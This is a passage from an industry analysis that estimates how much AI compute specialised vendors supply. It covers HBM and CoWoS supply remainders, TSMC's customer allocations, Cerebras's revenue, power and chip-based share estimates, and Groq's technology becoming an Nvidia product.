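Epoch AI labels the remainder "Other" and treats it as only a rough indication. Part of it is AI chips from designers outside the four, including Meta, Microsoft, Tesla, Huawei, Cambricon and Intel. TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2025) names Meta and Huawei as emerging large buyers of HBM, and neither is a specialised vendor. Some CoWoS wafers go to products other than AI accelerators. For example, Chan and colleagues allot 10,000 wafers in 2025 to Xilinx, AMD's programmable-chip business. The rest is unused capacity, parts that suppliers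 and design partners hold in stock, and estimation error.

The remainder's swings from quarter to quarter suggest that small vendors are not its main component. The HBM remainder fell from 36% of supply in the last quarter of 2024 to 15% in the next quarter and 3% by the end of 2025. The initial high coincided with a rush by Chinese companies to stockpile memory before US export controls took effect. SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung shipped about seven million HBM stacks to China in December 2024 alone, a volume Epoch AI values at $1.3 billion to $1.7 billion. The CoWoS remainder rose from 1% in the first quarter of 2025 to 17% in the second, as TSMC expanded capacity faster than the four designers used it.

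Because of stockpiling, a Chinese vendor could also sell chips in 2025 with memory that appears in the remainder for 2024. Cambricon's purchases would be too small to detect easily in either year. It sold about 110,000 chips in 2025, which required 8.8 million gigabytes of HBM at 80 gigabytes per chip. Epoch AI prices the older memory in Huawei's chips at $12 to $15 per gigabyte. At that price, Cambricon's memory would have cost $106 million to $132 million, or 3% to 4% of the year's remainder.

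Prices also distort the estimate. According to the Taiwanese news report *HBM供應吃緊 上修2027年價格展望 預估ASP年增達121%* (UDN), TrendForce expects the average HBM price to rise by 121% in 2027. A vendor using HBM bought before the increase could then make as many chips as a competitor while spending less than half as much on memory, so its share of memory spending would understate its share of compute.

The CoWoS remainder gives only a very loose upper bound on compute. The four designers' wafers went into chips totalling roughly 13 million H100e, or about 24 H100e per wafer. At the same rate, the other 83,000 wafers would provide 2 million H100e. The true figure is probably far lower, because much of the remainder never became AI chips and the smaller designers' chips are often less powerful.

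### Allocations by customer

A list of TSMC's customers gives a tighter limit on the remainder than subtraction does, because it separates Broadcom, Marvell and others from the companies too small to name. Chan and colleagues compiled such a list from checks with Asian suppliers, and their estimates include packaging by TSMC's competitors.

| Customer | CoWoS wafers, 2025 | CoWoS wafers, 2026 (forecast) |
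|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 425,000 | 875,000 |
| Broadcom (mostly Google's TPUs) | 85,000 | 290,000 |
| AMD, including Xilinx | 70,000 | 140,000 |
| Amazon, directly and through Alchip | 65,000 | 88,000 |
| MediaTek (Google's TPUs) | – | 40,000 |
| Marvell and GUC (design partners) | 17,000 | 31,000 |
| Others | 19,000 | 15,000 |
| Published total | 690,000 | 1,479,000 |

"Others" falls from 3% of the total in 2025 to 1% in 2026. At 24 H100e per wafer, its 19,000 wafers in 2025 would provide about 450,000 H100e, less than a quarter of the figure from Epoch AI's remainder. This is the better estimate of the upper limit for vendors that use CoWoS, but it could be too low. A start-up that orders through a design partner would be counted in that partner's row. The 2025 rows also add up to 9,000 wafers less than the published total, and that gap is about half the size of "Others".

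Packaging outside TSMC is a growing problem for the subtraction method because Epoch AI's estimate of CoWoS supply covers only TSMC. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese research firm, forecast in 2025 that other companies would provide 28% of the world's CoWoS-type capacity in 2026. One of them, SJSemi, serves Chinese demand, according to DIGITIMES's *Tech Forum 2025*. A Chinese vendor that has its chips packaged there can grow without using TSMC's capacity. The omission also affects the large designers. Morgan Stanley's figure for Nvidia in 2025 includes 35,000 wafers at Amkor, a packaging company. If Epoch AI's estimate of Nvidia's demand includes those wafers, TSMC's true remainder was about 18% rather than 13%.

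UDN's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍* reports a DIGITIMES forecast of 26 million high-end accelerators in 2027, 85.8% of them with TSMC packaging. That leaves about 3.7 million outside TSMC's figures, but these won't all come from small companies, because Amazon plans to use Intel's packaging for some Trainium3 chips.

CoWoS is also becoming less specific to AI accelerators. *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation* (Yang, 2026) reports that Morgan Stanley expects AMD to gain CoWoS share from Nvidia in 2027 because of demand for processors tied to agentic AI. A fall in Nvidia's share of packaging therefore does not necessarily mean that a competing accelerator has gained share.

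Forecasts of TSMC's total CoWoS capacity differ too much to estimate the remainder for 2027 by subtraction. Chan and colleagues projected in May 2026 that TSMC would reach 165,000 CoWoS wafers a month by the end of 2027. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* cites industry estimates of a target of 227,000 wafers a month for that year. Over twelve months, the difference is 744,000 wafers, more than TSMC's entire CoWoS supply in 2025.

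### Chips that use neither component

Vendors that rely on SRAM, such as Cerebras and Groq, can grow without affecting the HBM or CoWoS figures. The processor described in Cerebras's 2026 prospectus has 44 gigabytes of memory on the silicon itself, so it needs no HBM stacks or CoWoS package to connect them. Cerebras could therefore increase its output even if the four large designers used the world's entire supply of HBM and CoWoS.

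These chips do need logic wafers, but the logic remainder is far too large for their use to be visible in it. It includes processors for phones, personal computers and networking equipment, and Epoch AI thinks Apple alone probably uses more 3 nm wafers than all four AI designers combined. At one wafer per processor, ignoring spoiled wafers, 20,000 Cerebras processors a year would need 20,000 wafers, about half a per cent of the 2025 supply. Epoch AI's and SemiAnalysis's estimates of TSMC's 3 nm output that year differ by 93,000 wafers, more than four times what those processors would need.

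The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* reports SemiAnalysis's forecast that AI will take 86% of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2027, up from just under 60% in 2026. The smaller non-AI share would make a 3 nm remainder easier to interpret, but that remainder still would not cover Cerebras's current processor, which uses TSMC's 5 nm process.

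## Cerebras: a share estimated from accounts, megawatts and chip specifications

Cerebras barely appears in memory and packaging data, but its accounts show roughly how large it is. It listed on Nasdaq in May 2026 and now publishes quarterly results, which makes it the best-documented specialised vendor. Its 2025 revenue was about 0.25% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. Its share of the compute supplied that year was smaller, probably about 0.1% at most. Its share of new data-centre power could be 1% to 3% in 2026 and 2027 if it receives all the sites it has contracted for.

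### One processor per wafer

Cerebras makes one processor from each silicon wafer instead of cutting the wafer into many dies. The current version, the Wafer-Scale Engine 3 (WSE-3), is a square about 21.5 centimetres on each side. Each CS-3 computer contains one WSE-3, so the number of processors equals the number of systems.

Every wafer has defects, which would normally ruin a chip of this size. *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please* (Xie, Nanos and Kan, SemiAnalysis, 2026) explains how Cerebras gets around this. The WSE-3 consists of 84 identical blocks, with wiring across the narrow strips where a chipmaker would usually cut. It has 970,000 small cores, of which Cerebras enables 900,000, and the wiring bypasses the faulty ones. Nearly every wafer TSMC delivers can therefore go into a working system.

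About half of the WSE-3's silicon is SRAM. According to Cerebras's prospectus, the processor can read this memory at 21 petabytes per second, nearly a thousand times as fast as Nvidia's Rubin reads its HBM. When a model generates text for one user, a processor performs only about two operations with each parameter it reads. At 8-bit precision, a Rubin can therefore read enough data for only about 44 trillion operations per second, a tiny fraction of its peak. The WSE-3 can read enough for 42,000 trillion, which is more than it can perform, so memory is not its bottleneck.

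Graphics processors make up for slow memory by serving many users at once, since they can read each parameter once and use it for all of them. This raises total output but makes each user wait longer. Cerebras sells to customers who will pay for a shorter wait, such as programmers working with coding agents.

The disadvantage is limited capacity: each wafer holds only 44 gigabytes, so Cerebras has to divide a large model among many wafers. The connection between wafers is also slow, at 150 gigabytes per second, a sixth of the speed at which one Blackwell chip exchanges data with its neighbours. Cerebras therefore gives each wafer a few consecutive layers of the model and passes only small intermediate results between wafers. Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model by current standards, takes four wafers. The wafers must also store the text of every conversation in processed form. In May 2026 Cerebras's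 public service accepted at most 128,000 tokens per request, and almost half of the coding-agent requests that Xie and colleagues sampled were longer.

Xie and colleagues concluded that Cerebras could serve only relatively small models economically. They expected models with more than a trillion parameters to run at less than 1,000 tokens per second. Cerebras (2026) reported in its second-quarter results that it ran OpenAI's frontier model GPT-5.6 Sol at 750 tokens per second. Cerebras can evidently serve frontier models despite its limited memory, but that limit means each copy of a model needs more wafers.

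### The share by revenue

Cerebras's revenue grew from $24.6 million in 2022 to $510.0 million in 2025. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $51.2 billion in the three months to October 2025 alone. Four quarters at that rate would come to about $205 billion, which can serve as a yardstick:

2025: $510 million ÷ $205 billion ≈ 0.25%

2026: $950 million ÷ $205 billion ≈ 0.46%

The figure for 2026 is the midpoint of Cerebras's November forecast of $940 million to $960 million, reported in CNA's *Cerebras shares jump 17% on upbeat annual forecast, easing AI jitters* (2026). The resulting share is too high because Nvidia's sales were still rising. Nvidia forecast total revenue of $65 billion for its next quarter, up from $57.0 billion.

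Cerebras gained little ground on Nvidia in 2025. Its revenue rose 76% that year, while Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the October quarter was 66% higher than a year earlier.

Nvidia supplied about 66% of the world's new compute in late 2025. If a dollar bought as much compute from Cerebras as from Nvidia, Cerebras would have supplied about 0.16% of the world's new compute in 2025 (0.25% × 0.66). This estimate is too high, because a dollar bought less compute from Cerebras.

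### The share by power

Cerebras's largest contract is with OpenAI, which agreed in December 2025 to buy 750 MW of inference capacity. Cerebras will install it in stages from 2026 to 2028. The agreement is worth more than $20 billion and gives OpenAI an option on another 1,250 MW. Cerebras also needs data centres for these systems and for its other customers. Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Rival Cerebras Rallies 13% After-Hours* (2026) reports that Cerebras has contracted 700 gross megawatts of data-centre capacity for delivery by the end of 2027.

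Gross megawatts measure all the power a site can draw, including for cooling. IT megawatts measure only the power that reaches the computers, and operating megawatts measure only the capacity already running. Cerebras's August announcement combined live sites and sites still under contract in a single total of more than 600 MW, so it gives little indication of how much was operating. The OpenAI contract covers 750 MW of what Xie and colleagues call "AI inference compute capacity", which could mean either gross or IT power.

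The gap between gross and IT power is probably large for Cerebras, because the WSE-3 needs unusually cold water. At Cerebras's data centre in Oklahoma, chillers cool water to 5°C, and a heat exchanger then warms it to about 21°C before it reaches the processors. Nvidia's GB200 racks can use water as warm as 45°C, which often needs no chilling. The Oklahoma plant has 6,000 tons of refrigeration, enough to remove about 21 MW of heat. That is the heat from about 840 WSE-3 processors, at about 25 kW each.

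Cerebras's balance sheet gives a rough upper limit on the computing capacity it owns. At the end of June 2026 it owned property and equipment worth $987 million. Xie and colleagues estimate that the parts for a CS-3 and its supporting server cost about $350,000 before memory prices rose in late 2025, and $450,000 afterwards. At the lower cost, $987 million would buy about 2,800 systems, drawing 70 MW. The true number must be smaller, since the $987 million also includes buildings and other equipment. Any systems Cerebras rents from others would add to the capacity it operates.

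The sites' 700 gross megawatts could run about 350 MW of AI chips, because a data centre typically draws about twice as much power as its chips. Cerebras could have owned at most a fifth of that chip capacity in mid-2026.

Epoch AI's figures for Nvidia and Google allow a comparison with the wider market. The chips that the two companies supplied in the third quarter of 2025 draw 1,596 MW, so they need about 3,200 MW of data-centre power, or 12,800 MW at an annual rate. If Cerebras receives all 700 MW over 2026 and 2027, it will add an average of 350 MW a year:

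350 MW ÷ 12,800 MW ≈ 2.7%

This assumes that the two large companies do not grow. If the power needed for their new chips doubles in 2026 and again in 2027, Cerebras's 700 MW would be only about 0.9% of the two-year total. Some of the 700 MW will go to AMD processors, which Cerebras's cloud now uses to read users' prompts.

### The share by compute

Cerebras advertises the WSE-3's speed as 125 petaflops, or 125,000 trillion operations per second, at 16-bit precision. Xie and colleagues found that this figure assumes 8:1 sparsity, meaning that seven of every eight numbers in the calculation are zero. Converting Cerebras's systems to H100e requires the speed without that assumption (the dense speed), which is 15.6 petaflops. The WSE-3 is no faster at 8-bit precision, whereas most AI chips double their speed.

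An H100 performs about 1.98 dense petaflops at 8-bit precision, so one WSE-3 is worth:

15.6 ÷ 1.98 ≈ 7.9 H100e

The number of systems has to be estimated from Cerebras's accounts. Its hardware revenue in 2025 was $358.4 million, and the hardware it sold cost $204.7 million to supply. At $350,000 per system, that cost corresponds to about 585 systems. This estimate is probably a little high, because the cost also covers labour and warranty repairs.

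An estimate based on prices is similar. Xie and colleagues compare 24 CS-3 systems with five racks of Nvidia GB300 chips that the same customer could buy instead. Based on that comparison, Epoch AI's range of GB300 prices would imply a price of $570,000 to $735,000 per CS-3. At those prices, Cerebras's hardware revenue would equal the sale of 490 to 630 systems.

Cerebras also builds systems for its own cloud, and these do not appear in hardware revenue. It owned $437 million of property and equipment at the end of 2025, enough for at most 1,250 systems at $350,000 each. Adding these to the 585 sold gives an upper limit of 1,835 systems for the year, although some of the cloud systems were probably built in earlier years.

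The range seems about right given a forecast by Xie and colleagues, who expect Cerebras to ship about ten times as many systems by 2028 as it had shipped since it was founded. The OpenAI contract would require about 15,000 systems if the 750 MW is gross power and up to 30,000 if it is IT power. Dividing those figures by ten implies that Cerebras had shipped between 1,500 and 3,000 systems by the spring of 2026.

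The table compares these estimates with the 13.7 million H100e that Epoch AI's quarterly figures imply for 2025. In each range, the lower figure counts only the systems sold, and the higher figure adds the maximum number of systems in Cerebras's own cloud.

| Specification used for the WSE-3 | H100e per system | H100e supplied in 2025 | Share of world supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, compared at 8-bit precision | 7.9 | 4,600–14,500 | 0.03–0.11% |
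| Dense, compared at 16-bit precision | 15.8 | 9,200–29,000 | 0.07–0.21% |
| Advertised 125 petaflops | 63 | 37,000–116,000 | 0.27–0.85% |

Cerebras's share is eight times as large when calculated from the advertised figure as from the standard one. The choice of precision makes a twofold difference. On the standard measure, Cerebras supplied at most about half as much compute in 2025 as Cambricon.

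Cerebras's share is smaller by compute than by revenue because its systems are expensive for their peak speed. Dividing its 2025 hardware revenue by 585 systems gives about $613,000 each, or $78,000 per H100e, while Nvidia's B300 costs about $17,000 per H100e. The gap is larger for power, since a kilowatt of chip power provides about 0.32 H100e from a WSE-3 and 1.8 from a GB300. Cerebras's size relative to Nvidia is therefore almost six times as large when measured in megawatts as when measured in H100e.

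These ratios do not mean that Cerebras's customers are overpaying, because H100e does not reflect the WSE-3's advantage in generating text for a single user. In that task, the WSE-3 can use all of its 15.6 petaflops, while a Rubin can use very little of its peak.

### Sales, rentals and warrants

Revenue has become a worse guide to Cerebras's output because the company now rents out more of its systems. Cerebras records the full price of a system it sells on delivery, but the revenue from a system it keeps and rents out arrives over several years. Tom's Hardware's *Cerebras shares plunge nearly 20% after missing earnings expectations* (2026) points out that renting also requires Cerebras to pay for the hardware and the data centre long before it earns the money back.

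Suppose Cerebras delivers 1,000 systems at the start of October. If it sells them for $600,000 each, it records $600 million of revenue that year. If it rents them out for $250,000 a year each, it records only $62.5 million by the end of December, although the rentals will bring in $1 billion over four years. The compute supplied is the same, but that year's revenue differs by a factor of almost ten.

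Hardware made up 71% of Cerebras's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 and 37% a year later, after adjustments. Revenue therefore probably understates the recent growth in its new capacity. In the first half of 2026, its adjusted revenue doubled from a year earlier, but its spending on property and equipment tripled to $549 million.

Rentals can also produce revenue without any new chips. Techzine's *Cerebras stock drops 10 percent as margins fall short of rivals* (2026) reports that Cerebras was temporarily renting back systems it had already sold, to meet demand while it waited for more data centres. Those systems brought Cerebras hardware revenue first and cloud revenue later, but should count only once as supply.

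Warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price, distort the accounts in a different way. Cerebras gave OpenAI warrants for 33.4 million shares at a thousandth of a cent each. Most of the warrants take effect only as Cerebras delivers capacity, and some only if OpenAI uses its option to buy more. Accounting rules treat warrants given to a customer as a discount, so Cerebras must subtract their value from revenue over the life of the contract. Xie and colleagues calculate that the discount could reach $2.74 billion, or roughly a tenth of the revenue expected from OpenAI.

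Cerebras therefore also publishes "core" revenue, which adds back the value of warrants. It excludes pass-through revenue, which is customers' reimbursements for costs such as data-centre rent and electricity. The adjustments for the second quarter of 2026 were as follows.

| $ million | Hardware | Cloud and other services | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported revenue, second quarter of 2025 | 70.3 | 33.0 | 103.3 |
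| Reported revenue, second quarter of 2026 | 54.1 | 126.0 | 180.1 |
| Warrants added back | 28.0 | 16.2 | 44.3 |
| Pass-through revenue removed | 0 | −14.5 | −14.5 |
| Core revenue, second quarter of 2026 | 82.1 | 127.7 | 209.9 |

Reported hardware revenue fell 23% from the year before, but core hardware revenue rose 17%. The core figure is better for estimating compute because a discount does not reduce the number of chips delivered. The 2025 figures need no adjustment because Cerebras recorded no warrant discounts or pass-through revenue that year.

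### Promised and delivered capacity

At the end of September 2026, Cerebras had $26.1 billion of contracted revenue that it had not yet earned, about 27 times its forecast revenue for the year. Most of this comes from OpenAI. The total excludes Oracle and Microsoft, two large new customers that signed after September. Cerebras expects its first revenue from Microsoft in early 2027, and Oracle expects to offer a service on Cerebras hardware that summer.

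Cerebras is behind schedule in delivering the OpenAI capacity, according to the quarterly filing cited in *Cerebras Quartalszahlen*, a German article on the November results. By the end of September, it had provided less capacity than agreed, and the delays could continue into 2027. Since 1 October, Cerebras has owed OpenAI credits for the shortfall, and each day of delay also shortens the term of the affected part of the contract. Cerebras has already deducted the expected credits from the $26.1 billion, and its finance chief, Bob Komin, described them as relatively small.

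ServerNews' *Microsoft стала третьим клиентом-гиперскейлером Cerebras* (2026) reports that if capacity is more than 90 days late, the parties may cancel that portion of the contract. This rule could currently apply to about 5% of the total contract value, but nobody has cancelled anything so far.

Cerebras's chief executive, Andrew Feldman, blames a lack of data centres rather than chips. The company took longer than planned to sign contracts for sites and bring them into service. Demand is not the constraint in the short term, since Cerebras lacks the capacity for a broad launch of Ultrafast, a faster service that OpenAI previewed in August for GPT-5.6 Sol.

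Cerebras's fourth-quarter forecast supports this account. Zacks' *CBRS Q3 Earnings Beat Estimates, Revenues Rise on Strong Cloud Growth* (2026) reports that the company expects almost no growth in cloud revenue from the third quarter's $145 million, because new data centres will only begin to open in December. Yet Cerebras expects total core revenue to rise from $231 million to between $310 million and $330 million, so hardware revenue would have to roughly double, from $86 million to about $175 million. Cerebras evidently expects to have systems to sell while its own cloud is short of data-centre space.

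That jump will make the fourth quarter look much stronger than the third, but it is partly due to Cerebras recording revenue from sales immediately. If Cerebras had enough data centres to rent out the same systems instead, its revenue for the quarter would be lower.

### How fast the share could grow

Cerebras has several reasons to expect rapid growth. It has added production lines at contract manufacturers and plans to increase capacity more than tenfold during 2026. Shortages of HBM and CoWoS packaging do not limit its output, and Feldman says TSMC's 5 nm process is under less pressure than the newer ones, according to CNA's *Cerebras shares plummet 16% after results fail to impress investors*. Cerebras has also raised its 2026 revenue forecast twice, from $855 million to $865 million.

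Cerebras expects its revenue to triple in 2027. UA.News' *Cerebras shares rise 13% after quarterly report and Microsoft deal* cites a CNBC estimate of about $2.85 billion for that year. That would be 1.4% of the $205 billion yardstick for Nvidia, and a smaller share of what Nvidia earns in 2027.

Even if Cerebras supplies ten times as much compute in 2027 as in 2025, its share of the compute added worldwide will still be very small, because the whole market is growing quickly. Cerebras would add 46,000 to 145,000 H100e that year. If the market keeps growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, it will add about 86 million H100e in 2027. Cerebras would then supply between 0.05% and 0.17% of the total, about 1.6 times its share in 2025.

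An estimate from data-centre power capacity gives a similar result. If the 700 gross megawatts can run 350 MW of WSE-3 processors, they would provide about 110,000 H100e. The market would add about 120 million H100e over 2026 and 2027, so Cerebras's share would be about 0.09%.

Newer systems could raise these estimates. The CS-4, which Cerebras plans to adopt in early 2027, uses the same wafer design at a higher clock speed and higher power, according to Xie and colleagues. The CS-5, due in mid-2027, has a new processor. Even if every system delivered in 2027 had five times the dense compute of a CS-3, the upper estimate for that year would be only about 0.8%.

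Adding memory will be harder than adding compute. Cerebras more than doubled the SRAM on its wafer between the first and second generations, from 18 to 40 gigabytes, but the third has only 44. SRAM cells have almost stopped shrinking, so moving to TSMC's 3 nm process would give Cerebras little or no extra memory in the same area. Cerebras is exploring ways to bond a second wafer of memory to the first, but Xie and colleagues doubt it can do this soon.

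The main reason to doubt Cerebras's revenue forecasts is that it depends on a few customers. Two customers in the United Arab Emirates, the technology group G42 and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, provided about 86% of its revenue in 2025, according to Asianet Newsable's *Cerebras Stock Extends Tumble Overnight Despite $20B OpenAI Contract*. OpenAI is now taking their place. Patrick Moorhead, an industry analyst, argued that relying on OpenAI could be a bigger risk, because so much depends on a single contract.

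OpenAI has also lent Cerebras $1 billion. Cerebras can repay the loan by delivering capacity, in which case OpenAI waives the interest. If the agreement ends for any reason other than a serious breach by OpenAI, Cerebras may have to repay the balance immediately and could lose its largest customer at the same time. OpenAI is also developing an alternative, its own Jalapeño chip.

Amazon, Oracle and Microsoft could reduce Cerebras's dependence on OpenAI. Amazon plans to offer Cerebras's technology through its Bedrock service in early 2027, and Komin called the Oracle contract large. But Cerebras has not disclosed the value of the Microsoft deal, and none of the three is likely to match OpenAI's 750 MW soon.

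The investment firm Culper Research claims that Cerebras's wafers fail after about two years of use. Culper has bet that Cerebras's share price will fall, so it would profit if investors believed the claim. If the claim is correct, Cerebras would have to replace systems during OpenAI's contract, whose stages each last three to four years. Some of its future production would then go to replacements instead of new capacity, and its share of working AI compute would be smaller than an estimate based on its shipments.

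## Groq: a specialised vendor whose chips became an Nvidia product

Like Cerebras, Groq used SRAM to produce fast answers, and it expected about as much revenue in 2025 as Cerebras earned. In December 2025 it licensed its technology to Nvidia, which hired most of Groq's engineers. Nvidia now sells a newer Groq chip, and the compute from that chip counts as Nvidia's. Nvidia may supply far more compute with it in 2026 than Groq did in 2025.

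### How the chip works

Jonathan Ross, who had worked on Google's TPU, founded Groq. The company described its chip design in a 2020 paper, *Think Fast*, and later called the chip a language processing unit, or LPU.

According to Tom's Hardware, Groq left out the circuits that an ordinary processor uses, while a program runs, to predict the next instruction, reorder work to avoid delays, and keep copies of recently used data in caches. Instead, Groq's compiler, the software that translates a model into instructions, sets in advance what each part of the chip will do in every clock cycle. This predictable timing lets many chips pass data to one another on a fixed schedule.

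The design suits text generation for a single user, where delays add up with every token. Tom's Hardware's *How Nvidia's $20 billion Groq 3 LPU deal reshapes the Nvidia Vera* (2026) reports that Groq's early chips generated thousands of tokens per second for one user. Their weakness was memory, with only 230 megabytes of SRAM on each chip. Groq had originally designed them for convolutional neural networks, which mostly process images.

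Groq never managed to replace this chip with a product of its own. According to SemiAnalysis, it designed a second one to be made in Austin, Texas, by Samsung, a major investor in Groq, but design problems kept that chip off the market. Groq's main product therefore fell further behind those of its competitors, which were moving to much newer manufacturing processes.

If a dollar bought as much compute from Groq as from Nvidia, Groq's $500 million revenue forecast would imply about 0.16% of the world's new compute in 2025, or roughly 22,000 H100e. The true figure could be lower if Groq missed its forecast. It could be higher because Groq, like Cerebras, also rented out chips, through its GroqCloud service, so its revenue may understate how many it installed.

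### Where H100e breaks down

Groq's first chip shows how badly H100e can describe a processor that relies on SRAM. Groq rated it at about 750 trillion 8-bit operations per second, compared with 1,979 trillion for an H100. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 70 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, so storing it requires:

70 GB ÷ 0.23 GB per chip ≈ 305 chips

305 × (750 ÷ 1,979) ≈ 116 H100e

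A single H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory and can hold the same model. The Groq installation counts as 116 H100e but stores no more copies of the model than one H100 does.

Groq's whole output is an estimated 22,000 H100e, or about 58,000 of these chips, which together could hold only about 190 copies of the model. The same compute in actual H100s could hold 22,000 copies.

The Groq chips' advantage is speed. An H100 reads its memory at about 3.35 terabytes per second, so it needs at least 21 milliseconds to read the 70 gigabytes for each token, which limits a single user to about 48 tokens per second. Another 115 H100s, each with its own copy of the model, could serve many more users but wouldn't make any one answer faster. Splitting one copy among several H100s does make each answer faster, although the chips then spend time exchanging data.

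The best independent measurement of a Groq design's speed comes from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, which ran Gemma 4 31B, a model with 31 billion parameters, on hardware using the newer Groq 3 chip. With 100,000 tokens of context, the system produced 3,431 tokens per second for one user. The next-fastest public service produced 870. A single H100 could produce at most about 108, by the same calculation as before.

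The comparison with public services favours Groq 3 because Artificial Analysis tested it on a private service that handled one request at a time, while the public services were shared with other customers. The model was also small enough to fit into one rack of Groq chips, so the result is weak evidence of speed on the largest models.

Groq 3 improves the ratio of memory to compute only slightly. It has about 500 megabytes of SRAM and performs 1.23 petaflops at 8-bit precision, or about 0.62 H100e. Storing the 70-billion-parameter model would take 140 of these chips, which together count as 87 H100e.

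### What Nvidia paid for

Groq announced the deal on 24 December 2025 as a non-exclusive licence for its inference technology. Ross, Groq's president Sunny Madra and other members of the team moved to Nvidia. Groq stayed independent under a new chief executive, Simon Edwards, and kept GroqCloud. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Reaches Technology Licensing Deal With Startup Groq* (2025) reported that Nvidia would build Groq's chip design into future products.

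Of the $20 billion price, about $17 billion paid for the licence, and $3 billion in Nvidia shares went to employees who moved from Groq to Nvidia. The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026), citing Nvidia's annual report, says $13.0 billion of the licence fee was due at closing and $4.0 billion within a year. Nvidia still owed $3.96 billion of the fee at the end of April, according to its accounts (Nvidia, 2026).

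Nvidia's accounts suggest that it wanted much more than Groq's existing design. Nvidia valued Groq's developed technology at $2.5 billion and recorded $14.4 billion as goodwill, the part of a purchase price that a buyer cannot assign to specific assets. Goodwill includes the value of a skilled workforce, which accounting rules do not allow a company to list separately. A company records new goodwill only when it accounts for a deal as the purchase of a business, so Nvidia treated the licence much like an acquisition in its accounts.

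In a letter to Jensen Huang, the US senators Warren and Blumenthal (2026) argued that Nvidia had acquired Groq "in all but name" and had structured the deal to avoid antitrust review. Other companies can in principle license the same technology, but the senators pointed out that a licence is worth less without the engineers who would improve it. Two former Groq engineers sued the company's board in October 2026. They allege that up to 200 engineers, nearly all that Groq had, left for Nvidia, according to Antena 3's *Nvidia, în centrul unui proces*. Groq calls the lawsuit baseless.

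The deal may also have prevented future sales by a specialised vendor. OpenAI had reportedly considered Groq's chips for some inference work, but the talks ended after the deal, according to the senators' letter. OpenAI later agreed to buy 3 gigawatts of dedicated inference capacity from Nvidia, four times the firm commitment in its Cerebras contract. But Groq was far from certain to win a large order, because its second chip had failed.

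Groq's remaining business is a cloud company. In June 2026 it confirmed that it was raising $650 million to rebuild itself around inference services (Dina, 2026, *Groq’s $650M raise rebuilds it after Nvidia*). By August, investors in a $350 million funding round, including Nvidia, had valued it at $3.5 billion, about half its earlier valuation of $6.9 billion (Dina, 2026, *Groq closes $350M Series A at $3.5bn evaluation*).

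Downing (2026), in *Former Groq engineers sue board over $20 billion Nvidia deal*, reports that Groq has also given up chip design and plans to install Nvidia's Groq 3 systems. Groq therefore no longer fits the definition of a specialised vendor, and even the Groq 3 chips in its own data centres will count as Nvidia supply.

### What Nvidia has made of the design

Less than three months later, on 16 March 2026, Nvidia presented the Groq 3 LPU as part of its Vera Rubin platform, along with a rack called the Groq 3 LPX (Nvidia, 2026). Nvidia dropped its own planned inference chip, the Rubin CPX, to concentrate on shipping the LPU that year.

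Each LPX rack contains 256 chips with 128 gigabytes of SRAM in total, and delivers 315 petaflops at 8-bit precision, or about 159 H100e. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Unveils Vera Rubin Platform And Groq 3 Integration* (2026) puts one Groq 3 chip at a twenty-fifth of a Rubin processor's performance. On that basis, an LPX rack has about a seventh of the compute of Nvidia's main Rubin rack, which holds 72 processors.

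Nvidia sells the two racks for use together. In the simplest arrangement, the Rubin processors process the user's prompt and the Groq chips generate the answer. Nvidia can also split the work within each layer of the model, so that Rubin handles attention, the step that uses earlier text and needs a lot of memory, and the Groq chips do the remaining calculations. Alternatively, a small model on the Groq chips can propose the next few tokens for a larger model on Rubin to check.

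For a model with two trillion parameters, Nvidia measured a gain of three to five times over Rubin alone. Some of that gain may come just from using more hardware. Storing all the parameters at 8-bit precision would take about 4,000 Groq 3 chips, or 16 racks, which together have more than twice the peak compute of a 72-processor Rubin rack.

Samsung makes the chips on a 4-nanometre process. They use neither HBM nor TSMC's CoWoS packaging, so Nvidia's shares of the world's HBM and CoWoS supply will slightly understate how much compute it sells.

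Nvidia (2026) announced on 24 August that the LPX was in full production. The cloud company Nebius was the first to adopt it, and Amazon had said in March that it would deploy Groq 3 chips. Nvidia expects substantial demand from programmers. Huang said that Groq chips would make up a quarter of data-centre capacity for coding (Avcıoğlu, 2026, *Nvidia begins production of Groq AI racks after $20B purchase*).

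The only detailed volume forecast comes from reports about Nvidia's suppliers. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s 35x AI Inferencing Leap Arrives Early* (2026) gives an initial estimate that the manufacturer Foxconn will deliver 6,000 LPX racks in 2026 and 10,000 in 2027. The 2027 figure excludes racks with a later chip, the LP40. In compute, the forecast amounts to:

2026: 6,000 × 159 ≈ 950,000 H100e

2027: 10,000 × 159 ≈ 1.6 million H100e

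The estimate for 2026 looks high. Full production was only announced in late August, and 6,000 racks would need more than 1.5 million chips. Tom's Hardware reported in March that Samsung had raised production from about 9,000 wafers to about 15,000. If 15,000 wafers were the whole year's supply, each wafer would have to yield about 102 working chips. That would be possible only if the Groq 3 were much smaller than the dies in Nvidia's largest processors.

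Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform brought in nearly $20 billion in the quarter to 25 October, out of $107.6 billion for data centres as a whole, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). The LPX is only one of the platform's products, so these figures do not isolate its revenue.

These sales could also distort the count of Nvidia's other chips. Revenue from LPX racks would probably fall within the total that Epoch AI divides among Nvidia's graphics processors. Unless Epoch AI's model separates out this revenue, it would attribute the revenue to Rubin processors and overestimate how many Nvidia made.

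### A falling share for a spreading technology

The table shows how much the change of vendor matters, assuming the rack forecast is right and the world adds about 34 million H100e in 2026, 2.5 times what it added in 2025.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New compute from Groq designs | 22,000 H100e | 950,000 H100e |
| Share of the world's new compute | 0.16% | 2.8% |
| Vendor credited | Groq | Nvidia |
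| Contribution to the specialised share | 0.16% | About zero |

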